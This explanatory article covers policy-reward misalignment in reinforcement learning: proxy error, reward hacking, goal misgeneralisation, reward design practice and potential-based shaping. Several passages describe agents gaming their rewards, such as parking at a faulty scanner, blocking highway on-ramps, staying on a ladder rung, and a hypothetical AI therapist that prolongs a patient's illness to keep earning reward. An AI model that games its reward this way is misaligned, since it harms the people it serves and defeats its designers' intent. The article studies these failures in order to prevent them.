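# Policy-reward misalignment in reinforcement learning: how a fixed reward stops matching a changing policy

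## What does it mean for a reward to stop matching a policy?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a score for what it does. Engineers have used this approach to train programs that play board games and video games, to control simulated robots, and more recently to adjust the language models behind chatbots. In every case, somebody has to write or train the rule that produces the score. Policy-reward misalignment occurs when that rule stays the same while the program's behaviour changes, until the rule no longer guides the behaviour towards what the designer wanted.

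### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program being trained, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the agent takes an action based on its current state, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the text of a conversation so far. The environment then responds with a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The reward function gives a number for each step or, with language models, often for a whole finished answer. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

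Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it after 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours the quicker route. It also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

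At the start, the agent does not know which actions earn reward, so it has to explore by trying some whose results it cannot predict. In one common method, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest on most steps and a random action on the rest, perhaps one step in ten. Exploration usually lowers reward in the short run, but an agent that never explores may never discover a better course of action. Exploration also takes the agent into situations that nobody had in mind when they wrote the reward.

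This formal setup does not include the task objective, which is what the designer actually wants done. The objective exists in people's heads, and often they could not write it down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, treat this as one of the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real-world problems. For example, a self-driving car should arrive soon, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law, but each of these goals is hard to measure and harder to weigh against the others. Designers therefore train the agent on a substitute, called a proxy reward. A proxy can be very good, but how good it is depends on what the agent does, and a little mathematics makes this dependence exact.

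### An error counts as often as the policy meets it

Two policies in the same environment see different parts of it, much as a beginner at chess sees few endgames. The visitation distribution, which some papers call the occupancy measure, records the difference. For every state *s* and action *a* it gives the share of its time that a policy π spends in that state taking that action, with later steps counting for less because of discounting. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition equivalent to this one:

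$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

P<sub>π</sub> is the probability that an agent following π is in state *s* and takes action *a* at time *t*. The factor (1 − γ) rescales the result so that all the shares sum to 1. With the same rescaling, the expected return of a policy becomes an average reward per step:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A policy's expected reward is the sum, over everything the agent could do, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it. The reward and the policy are separate factors, so a fixed reward function can have a very different effect on training when the policy changes.

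Now let the proxy reward R̃ be the true reward R plus an error *e*, which may differ from place to place. Putting both into the formula and subtracting gives

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The proxy overrates a policy by its average error over the states and actions that policy visits. Even a huge error has no effect in a state the agent never visits. An error of the same size everywhere is also harmless, because it raises every policy's score equally without changing their ranking. Uneven errors do damage once the agent can spend more time where the proxy reward is too high.

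Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for each step of useful work. The reward is correct everywhere except in one corner, where a faulty scanner registers deliveries that never took place. The robot gets 5 points for each step it stands there, even though it does nothing useful. Early in training, it ends up in the corner by chance on 0.1% of its steps. The average error is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 points per step, so the proxy reward averages 1.004 points per step while the true reward averages 0.999. An engineer who checked a thousand random steps would expect to see the corner once.

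A later policy spends 30% of its steps in the corner. The average error is now 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the proxy shows 2.2 while the true figure has fallen to 0.7. The reward function hasn't changed. The training chart looks like a success because reward has more than doubled, but the robot does about 30% less work. Each step it moves from ordinary work to the corner gains 4 points of proxy reward, and training reinforces behavior that increases that reward. If its early policy had never entered the corner, the robot might have kept doing ordinary work for a long time, even with the same faulty scanner.

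By the same arithmetic, finding that a reward is nearly always right on a sample of behaviour does not show that it is safe to optimise. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that a reward function learned from data can have low error on that data and still produce a policy with large regret, meaning one whose return falls far short of the best available. The paper calls this an error-regret mismatch and attributes it mainly to the way optimisation changes which situations the policy visits. For the robot, the early error is only 0.005, but the regret is the 0.3 points of useful work per step that the later policy fails to do.

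### Validity, coverage and informativeness

Giving too much reward in a corner is only one way a fixed reward can fail a changed policy. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models for creative writing and roleplay, distinguishes failures of validity, coverage and informativeness. It starts from a loop in which the reward shapes each update to the policy, and the updated policy changes the behaviour to which the reward applies. A reward that was reliable for the initial policy can therefore become unreliable later. The three categories were meant for rewards computed by a language model, but they also apply fairly easily to the warehouse.

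Validity fails when the agent gets high reward without the intended behaviour, as the robot in the corner does. In the formula, *e* is large and positive exactly where the agent now spends more of its time.

Coverage fails when the policy begins to produce behaviour that the reward does not represent. Suppose the robot learns to drive much faster than anyone expected, and parcels start to break. The designer had only watched slow robots, so the reward has no term for breakage. The robot gets the same reward whether a parcel arrives whole or in pieces, and because driving faster makes deliveries earlier, it has a mild incentive to keep doing so. The unrepresented behaviour can also be good. A robot that starts sorting parcels by destination on the way gets no reward for it, and further training may well remove the habit.

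Informativeness fails when the reward no longer separates better from worse among the policy's current behaviours. Say the robot gets full marks for any delivery under five minutes. This threshold is a useful guide while deliveries take between three and nine minutes. Once they all take less than four, the reward has reached saturation, and a two-minute delivery earns no more than one that takes almost four. The error formula is a poor guide to this kind of failure because the reward's average error may be small even though rewards no longer vary across the current policy's behaviour.

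A loss of spread in the rewards is especially serious for language models, because common training methods rely only on comparisons among several answers to the same question. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use one such method, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the best gets +4 and the worst gets −4, and the policy shifts towards the best and away from the worst. If all four score 8, each gets zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Huang and colleagues report that reward models (networks trained on judgements of quality to produce rewards) often give nearly identical scores within a group, especially late in training, when the answers have grown more alike.

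These failures overlap. The fast robot that breaks parcels could count as a coverage failure, because the reward has no term for breakage, or as a validity failure, because the robot gets a high score for bad work. Identical scores are also ambiguous because, as Li and colleagues point out, they can come from criteria too generic to express the differences between answers or from a scoring method that squeezes different answers into the same narrow range. The labels are more useful as a checklist of things to look for than as a way to assign each case to a single category.

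### Neighbouring terms

"Policy-reward misalignment" has no settled definition, and similar phrases in the literature mean quite different things. Huang and colleagues describe a misalignment between the reward model and the policy that results when the policy keeps shifting while the reward model stays fixed, which is very close to the sense intended here. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a study of training with random rewards, defines "reward misalignment" as the loss of credit that correct answers should have received but random labels divert elsewhere, which can happen even when the policy has not changed. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use "objective mismatch" for a gap in the reasoning of practitioners, who assume without proof that when the current policy scores higher with the reward model, it will also do better in later evaluation.

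The phrase is useful for describing a relation between a fixed reward, a policy that has changed, and a task objective that the reward once served well enough. Three better-established ideas are closely related.

The nearest related concept is reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, say that it occurs when optimisation systematically shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward and degrade the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues offer a stricter test. They begin with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Hacking has occurred if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. The proxy is average vehicle speed, and the true reward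 is the negative of total commute time. The two correlate under human-like driving. The optimised policy blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380.

Reward hacking of this kind is a validity failure caused by a change in the policy, so it also counts as policy-reward misalignment. But each can occur without the other. On the broader definition, a reward can be open to hacking from the start, with no earlier policy that it guided well. And a robot that has stopped improving because every delivery earns the full reward is a case of misalignment without hacking.

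Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with policy-reward misalignment. Wang and colleagues list it among the near-synonyms of reward hacking, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates it from cases in which the goal itself was an imperfect proxy. The report's distinction is better, because goal misgeneralisation can occur when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system receiving correct feedback throughout training and keeping its abilities in a new situation, but pursuing a different goal there. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which touching a coin earns 10 points and reaching the far wall earns none. During training, the coin was always at the far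 right of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem without any change to the reward.

This suggests a rough test. Take the new, unwanted behaviour and score it with the original reward. The robot in the corner scores 5 points a step, so the reward is at fault. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert partner, and that went on following when they swapped the partner for one that took the spheres in the wrong order. It collected penalty after penalty. There the reward was doing its job and the policy had learned the wrong lesson. (The test is no help with coverage failures, where the score barely reacts either way.)

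A second experiment by Shah and colleagues is closer to policy-reward misalignment, because the agent's own progress creates the new situation. The agent earns reward by chopping trees in a small grid world, where trees grow back more slowly the fewer are left, and it learns continuously, with no resets. As it gets better at chopping, it strips most of its environments bare and then earns almost nothing for a long period before it learns to leave some trees standing. Unlike in policy-reward misalignment, the reward fell as the policy destroyed the forest, and this eventually corrected the policy. When the regrowth rate was allowed to fall to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and the reward was still correct but could no longer help it recover.

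A third related concept is the "reward-result gap" of Leike and colleagues. This is the difference between the reward the agent receives and the reward it seems to be optimising, which is the one a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour. The gap can appear even when the reward is correct, because rewards may be too rare, badly shaped or on the wrong scale, training may stall, or the agent may explore too little. The robot in the corner has almost no reward-result gap once it parks there for good, since it is doing what earns the most. A robot that never leaves its charging station, because it has never happened to make a delivery, has a large gap even though its reward is correct.

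Both problems arise in reward shaping, which adds reward for intermediate steps so that the agent learns faster. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but even it does not guarantee that the agent will find that policy. Leike and colleagues suggest that a designer may have to tailor the reward to the agent's particular weaknesses, for example by shaping the reward to steer the agent away from unsafe states, rather than base it only on human intentions. A reward tailored to one policy's weaknesses may be a poor fit for the next policy, whose weaknesses will be different.

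## Why does a designed reward cover only the behaviour its designer expected?

The designer of the warehouse robot did not foresee a faulty scanner in a corner. Nobody can foresee every situation, so a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, tests it on whatever agent is available, and stops revising it when the behaviour looks right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should allow for this by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only for the situations the designer considered.

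### A reward as evidence

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. Her training map has dirt, grass and targets, and her reward works well on it. The robot is then deployed somewhere that also has lava. Alice never thought about lava, so she didn't choose the value her reward assigns to it. A robot that follows the reward literally will drive through the lava if that route is shorter.

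The reward for a route ξ is w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) measures how much of each terrain the route crosses and w holds a weight for each terrain. Alice wrote the weights w̃, and the weights w* would express what she wants. The robot has to infer w* from w̃ and the training map M̃.

It first plans routes on Alice's own map using her reward, w̃, and records the average terrain counts, φ̃. Suppose these are nine squares of dirt, one of grass, one target and no lava.

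Next comes an assumption about Alice. She is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces on the training map, judged by what she really wants:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*}\cdot\tilde\phi)$$

The number β stands for her skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a high β she nearly always writes one that works. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round, to give the probability of each candidate w for the true weights:

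$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the prior, meaning how plausible the weights were before the robot saw Alice's reward. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written. If the robot didn't divide by Z̃(w), it would favour weights that make all routes look good, even though such weights don't explain why Alice chose this reward over another. Computing Z̃(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

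The lava count in φ̃ is zero, so the lava weight drops out of the top of the fraction. It also drops out of Z̃, because no reward Alice might have written could send a robot over lava on a map that has none. Lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 therefore fit her choice equally well, and the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, so long as the prior treats lava separately from the other terrains. Her choice is evidence about the grass weight, however, because she could have written a reward that sent the robot across more grass and didn't.

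The uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it, and planning with the average weights would ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of weights from the inferred distribution, score each square by the worst reward that any sampled weights give it, and pick the route with the best total. Some of the sampled weights give lava a very low reward, so the planner avoids it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has figures for a similar small grid, with one tile whose reward is estimated as −1, give or take 10. The expected return is 8.0 for cutting across the tile and 5.2 for the detour. Subtracting two standard deviations for risk lowers the shortcut to 2.7, so the agent takes the detour.

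In the lava experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious planner ran into lava substantially less often than the literal planner, even when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 noisy sensor readings for each square. Both planners did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because a planner may head for a lava square mislabelled as a target.

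Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the cautious planner also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several rewards, each designed for a different environment, which reduces how much is unfamiliar but can't eliminate it.

The method also assumes that Alice foresaw roughly what a competent robot would do with her reward anywhere on the training map. A designer who has watched only a half-trained robot has foreseen much less. To her, a place that only a skilled robot can reach is as unfamiliar as lava, even if it is on the training map.

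### How people write rewards

Most designers tune a reward by watching half-trained agents. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, and reconstructed the full reward for ten of them, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight groups explained how they had designed their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until the driving was satisfactory. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than any they watched while tuning. If so, designers tune the reward without having seen how the final policy behaves.

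One of the review's eight checks for a reward is for unsafe shaping. The first step is to find any term that rewards a way of driving rather than a result. The second is to ask whether the designers used a shaping method with a known guarantee, or made a persuasive case that theirs does no harm. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly had terms that rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, keeping further from other vehicles, or not changing lanes. These behaviours are reasonable in ordinary traffic, which is what the designer was imagining. But a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian ahead is behaving unpredictably.

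Another check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, which is clearly better. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher total. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how easily this happens. Four steps of progress at +1 each and a crash at −1 add up to +3, while the parked car gets 0. One published reward in the lecture gives a car 1 point per step at 80 km/h and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at that speed outweigh a crash.

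The two rewards that passed were hardly strict. Knox and colleagues worked out how often a car could crash before each reward would rate driving no better than staying parked. Even the most cautious of the nine would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

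A crash penalty low enough to let a beginner learn to drive can be far too lenient once it drives well. Suppose a car gets 10 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages −20, so training teaches it to stay parked, and it never learns to drive. If the penalty is cut to 9, the beginner averages +0.5 and keeps driving. But as the car improves, the same reward still favours driving over parking whenever it crashes on fewer than 10 trips in 19. Knox and colleagues make the general point that how well a given collision penalty works depends on the current policy, and that its effective weight would generally need to rise as the driving improves.

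### Rewards fitted to one learner

Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had refined their latest one this way. Asked how they wrote the first version, 15 said they had used intuition about how the agent would learn, and 13 had built in knowledge of how it should behave. Only ten had started from a performance objective for the task. (They could tick several answers.)

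The researchers then gave 30 participants, most of them PhD students and all with some background in reinforcement learning, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Those who trained the ten best agents won a $10 bonus.

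With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid, meaning that the best policy under the reward did as well at the real task as any policy could. Only 47% stayed valid when food and water were in opposite corners. One reward that failed there gave 0.5 points for the middling condition of being hungry but not thirsty. An agent gains more by going to eat when the food is close, but when it is far away, the best policy is to stay by the water and drink forever, which can earn nearly 100 points over 200 steps. Booth and colleagues attribute much of this failure to how participants chose the numbers. Most (83%) ranked how good each condition is at a given moment, and only about 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time.

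Participants also fitted their rewards to the particular learner they were using. For the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, the researchers retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did far better than the submitted one on at least one algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward scored 138,092 over all of training, compared with 1,031 for the submitted one. This is a fairly loose measure of overfitting because the retraining used standard settings instead of each participant's own.

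In a cleaner, computational experiment from the same paper, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did at the real task, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.04 and 0.12. Switching algorithms had a similar effect. On the same grid, one reward produced a total of 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another called A2C, which had evidently never learned the task. These results come from one toy problem, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a reward whose results depend this much on the learner may be unreliable once the learner changes.

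Better feedback helps designers somewhat. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the total their reward gave each recorded landing. Six also saw a score for how often the reward ranked pairs of landings as an expert had. Agents trained on this group's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and results varied a lot within them. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and the score can only reflect behaviour in the recordings.

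### Means mistaken for ends

Many of the terms in these rewards describe means rather than ends. Designers reward a car for driving in the centre of its lane because they believe this leads to safe arrivals, not because they value the position itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion of the two can produce the worst possible behaviour.

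The example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the middle state, where it loses 1 point per step and can stay indefinitely. One more move takes it to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest average any agent can earn. Now suppose the designer, knowing that the middle state leads to the goal, rewards it with +1 instead of −1. Everything else in the reward is correct.

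| What the agent does | True reward per step | Designer's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

Staying in the middle now scores slightly higher than the alternatives under the designer's reward, so an agent that maximises this reward will stay there forever, at a true cost of 1 point per step. It would have done better never to move. The designer's error was 2 points, in a problem where the goal pays 100. An agent that keeps moving encounters the error once every 102 steps, so the reward overrates its behaviour by an average of only 0.02 points per step, but this rises to the full 2 points per step once the agent settles in the middle.

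The switch is also abrupt. With a reward of 0.98 for the middle state, the best policy is still to move on, and the mistake does no harm. Above about 0.99, the best policy is to stay put. A designer who tested only 0.98 would see no sign that a slightly higher reward changes the best policy.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version. The value of a state is the reward that an agent can expect from there onwards, measured against its long-run average. The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Their theorem concerns rewards that blend the true reward with value:

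$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here r̂ is the designer's reward, r is the true reward and V<sub>*</sub> is the value. The constants c > 0 and k only rescale and shift the reward, and β (unrelated to Alice's skill) is the share of value in the blend. However small β is, the agent gets stuck in the middle state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a share of just over 2% is enough.

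Two features of the environment make it this fragile. The state with the high reward is hard to revisit, and the agent can stay indefinitely in a state with high value and poor reward. Removing the first feature would remove most of the danger. If ε is 0.5, the agent can return to the goal about every four steps, and staying in the middle state becomes the best policy only if that state's reward is more than 33 points.

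The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that their definition of blending is too strict for real settings. They do describe a similar real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed on the top rung and kept collecting reward. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded for each short spell in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient leaves and generates no more reward, so the therapist may get the most reward from endless short spells that never build up to a cure.

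To judge how bad such outcomes are, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's performance with what would have happened if no agent had been deployed. The agent stuck in the middle state does worse than this baseline if the alternative is to remain in the common state. A robot that knocks over a vase also does worse than the baseline, but the paper gives this as an example of harm well short of catastrophe.

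### Why not reward only the outcome?

A careful designer could seemingly avoid these problems by rewarding only the goal. Textbooks have long recommended this, and Knox and colleagues summarize the advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

An agent learns nothing from a reward it never receives. If only one sequence of 20 moves reaches the goal, and each move is a choice among four directions, an agent moving at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the agent can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Driving has a milder form of this problem, because much of what makes a trip good or bad comes at its end, perhaps an hour after the decisions that caused it. Designers use shaping to give the agent something to learn from in the meantime.

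Even so, designers shape rewards more than they need to. In the grid world with food and water, 97% of participants shaped their rewards, although all the available algorithms could learn from a plain reward for not being hungry. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards that participants had written, the plain one performed best for two of the four algorithms they tried. The objection is therefore a good one when an agent can find success by chance, without guidance.

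Rewarding outcomes still requires foresight, because somebody has to list them. For a car, Knox and colleagues name eight, including collisions, fuel, wear and effects on everyone outside the vehicle. Anything left off the list has no effect on the reward, just as broken parcels had no effect on the warehouse reward. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a systematic way to make the list. The designer starts from the fundamental objectives, finds measurable outcomes that capture them, and sets the weights by asking people which results they prefer.

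Booth and colleagues suggest writing two separate rewards, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it. The designer can then retune the learning reward whenever the learner changes and still judge every policy by the task reward. Of the eight shaped driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none used potential-based shaping or any other method with a guarantee, and none of the papers stated which part of the reward defined the task and which part was meant to help learning.

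## When does a shaping bonus change which behaviour is best?

In a well-known failure of shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of every circle led towards the goal and earned reward, and the rest brought no penalty.

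The other classic case is a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. A team needs the ball to win, but as Murphy explains, an agent with this bonus might learn to repeatedly touch the ball and break contact instead of trying to win.

In both cases the agent can undo the rewarded step without penalty and then take it again. Repeating this can yield more reward than finishing the task, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't help.

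### How a loop can beat the goal

A robot starts in a long corridor, 20 steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and the reward for the first step is not discounted. A robot that walks straight to the goal gets the reward on its twentieth step, for a discounted return of 0.99<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.83, while a robot that never arrives gets 0.

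Now add a bonus of 0.1 for each step that brings the robot nearer to the goal, and deduct nothing for a step back. The walk to the goal collects 20 bonuses and the goal reward:

$$0.1\,(1+0.99+\dots+0.99^{19}) + 0.99^{19} \approx 1.82 + 0.83 = 2.65$$

A robot that steps forward and back for ever gets the bonus on every other step:

$$0.1\,(1+0.99^2+0.99^4+\dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

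The loop is worth nearly twice as much as the goal. Even a robot that chooses the direction of each step by coin toss would average about 4.77 if the corridor behind it is long enough, so a beginner moving at random would have to give up reward to learn the task. The best plan is to walk 19 steps, stop just short of the goal and move back and forth there, which earns 5.85.

A smaller bonus would have been harmless. One step from the goal, the robot can enter, which earns 1 plus the bonus, or shuttle outside forever, which is worth about 49.7 times the bonus. Shuttling is better once the bonus exceeds about 0.0205. A bonus of 0.02 leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but with a bonus of 0.021 the robot does best by never entering the goal. A designer who tested only 0.02 would see no warning, as with the middle state that Marklund and colleagues studied.

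### Paying for a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't cause this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential when it moves from *s* to the next state *s*′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent trains on the task reward plus F. By the theorem, the policies that are best under this sum are exactly those that are best under the task reward alone.

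To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses along a path. For the first three steps they are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]$$

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*<sub>1</sub>) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ<sup>2</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>2</sub>), and so on down the line, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. After *N* steps only the two ends remain:

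$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero because γ<sup>N</sup> does. The remaining term, −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), depends only on where the agent started, which the policy can't influence. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so their ranking can't change. This argument doesn't depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so the result holds for any dynamics and any distribution of starting states, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes.

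If the potential in the corridor is −0.1 times the distance to the goal, it is −2.0 at the start and 0 at the goal. Shaping then adds 2.00 to every return. The walk to the goal gives 2.83 and the loop gives 2.00, so the gap is 0.83, which equals the discounted task reward.

| What the robot does | Task reward only | +0.1 per step nearer | +0.1 nearer, −0.1 back | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
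| Walks to the goal | 0.83 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.83 |
| Shuttles at the start | 0 | 5.03 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| Walks 19 steps, then shuttles | 0 | 5.85 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The fourth column shows the obvious repair, which is to subtract as much reward for a step back as a step forward adds. This stops the loop, but it still treats three equally useless behaviours differently, which can change which behaviour is best. Suppose that going through the door at the end gives the robot a reward of −0.05 instead of 1. The robot should then stay out. With the obvious repair, the last step gives 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and waiting outside gives 0, so the robot goes in. The potential-based bonus also adds 0.1 for the last step, but it adds 0.001 for each step that the robot waits outside, which comes to a discounted total of 0.1 over an endless wait. Waiting is then better by 0.05,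 as it should be. The 0.001 comes from the discount factor in the formula for F.

The robot can also gain slightly by going in a loop, because the first step forward from the start earns 0.119 and the step back loses only 0.080. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this is consistent with the theorem. The bonuses in a loop can be positive, as long as they add up over time to what any other behaviour would have earned. This is a weaker guarantee than the one people sometimes state, that a loop earns no potential-based reward.

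A shaping bonus is in effect an error that the designer deliberately adds to the task reward, so the earlier formula for a proxy's error applies to it. A potential-based bonus varies from state to state, but its average per step is the same however a policy divides its time among the states. In the corridor, that average is 0.02. The policy therefore cannot raise its average bonus, however much it changes during training.

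The three-state problem of Marklund and colleagues shows the difference this makes. The designer in effect added 2 points for every step in the middle state, and the agent stayed there forever. If the designer had instead given the middle state a potential of 2, with no discounting, the agent would have gained 2 points on entering, gained nothing for staying and lost 2 points on leaving. The average reward per step would then have been the true −1 for staying and the true 0.97 for moving on.

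Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies even when the potential is wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this property and uses a model that interprets images to supply the potential. A potential that rises as the robot moves away from the goal would be poor guidance, but reaching the goal would still be the best behaviour.

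### Are other bonuses ever safe?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, and neither does adding a potential-based bonus. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Suppose two routes of equal length lead from A to B, and a shaping bonus adds 0.3 more in total to the left-hand route than to the right-hand one. If the right-hand route is truly better by 0.2, the bonus makes the agent go left instead. A potential-based bonus couldn't do this, because its total depends only on the endpoints and the number of steps, which are the same for both routes.

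Other bonuses can still be harmless. Bahrpeyma reads the converse to mean only that no other form is safe for all dynamics. In the corridor, the bonus of 0.02 for each step nearer the goal was safe even though it isn't derived from a potential, but only because the goal reward was large enough. With a goal reward of 0.9 instead of 1, a bonus of 0.02 would have been too large.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies every reward change that preserves the best policies in a given task. One such change shifts reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if a button is equally likely to open the left or the right door, a reward of 1 for either door is equivalent to a reward of 2 for the left and 0 for the right, since each press earns 1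 on average. The two schemes are equivalent only at these odds. If the mechanism wears until the left door opens nine times in ten, a press earns an average of 1.8 under the second scheme but still earns 1 under the first.

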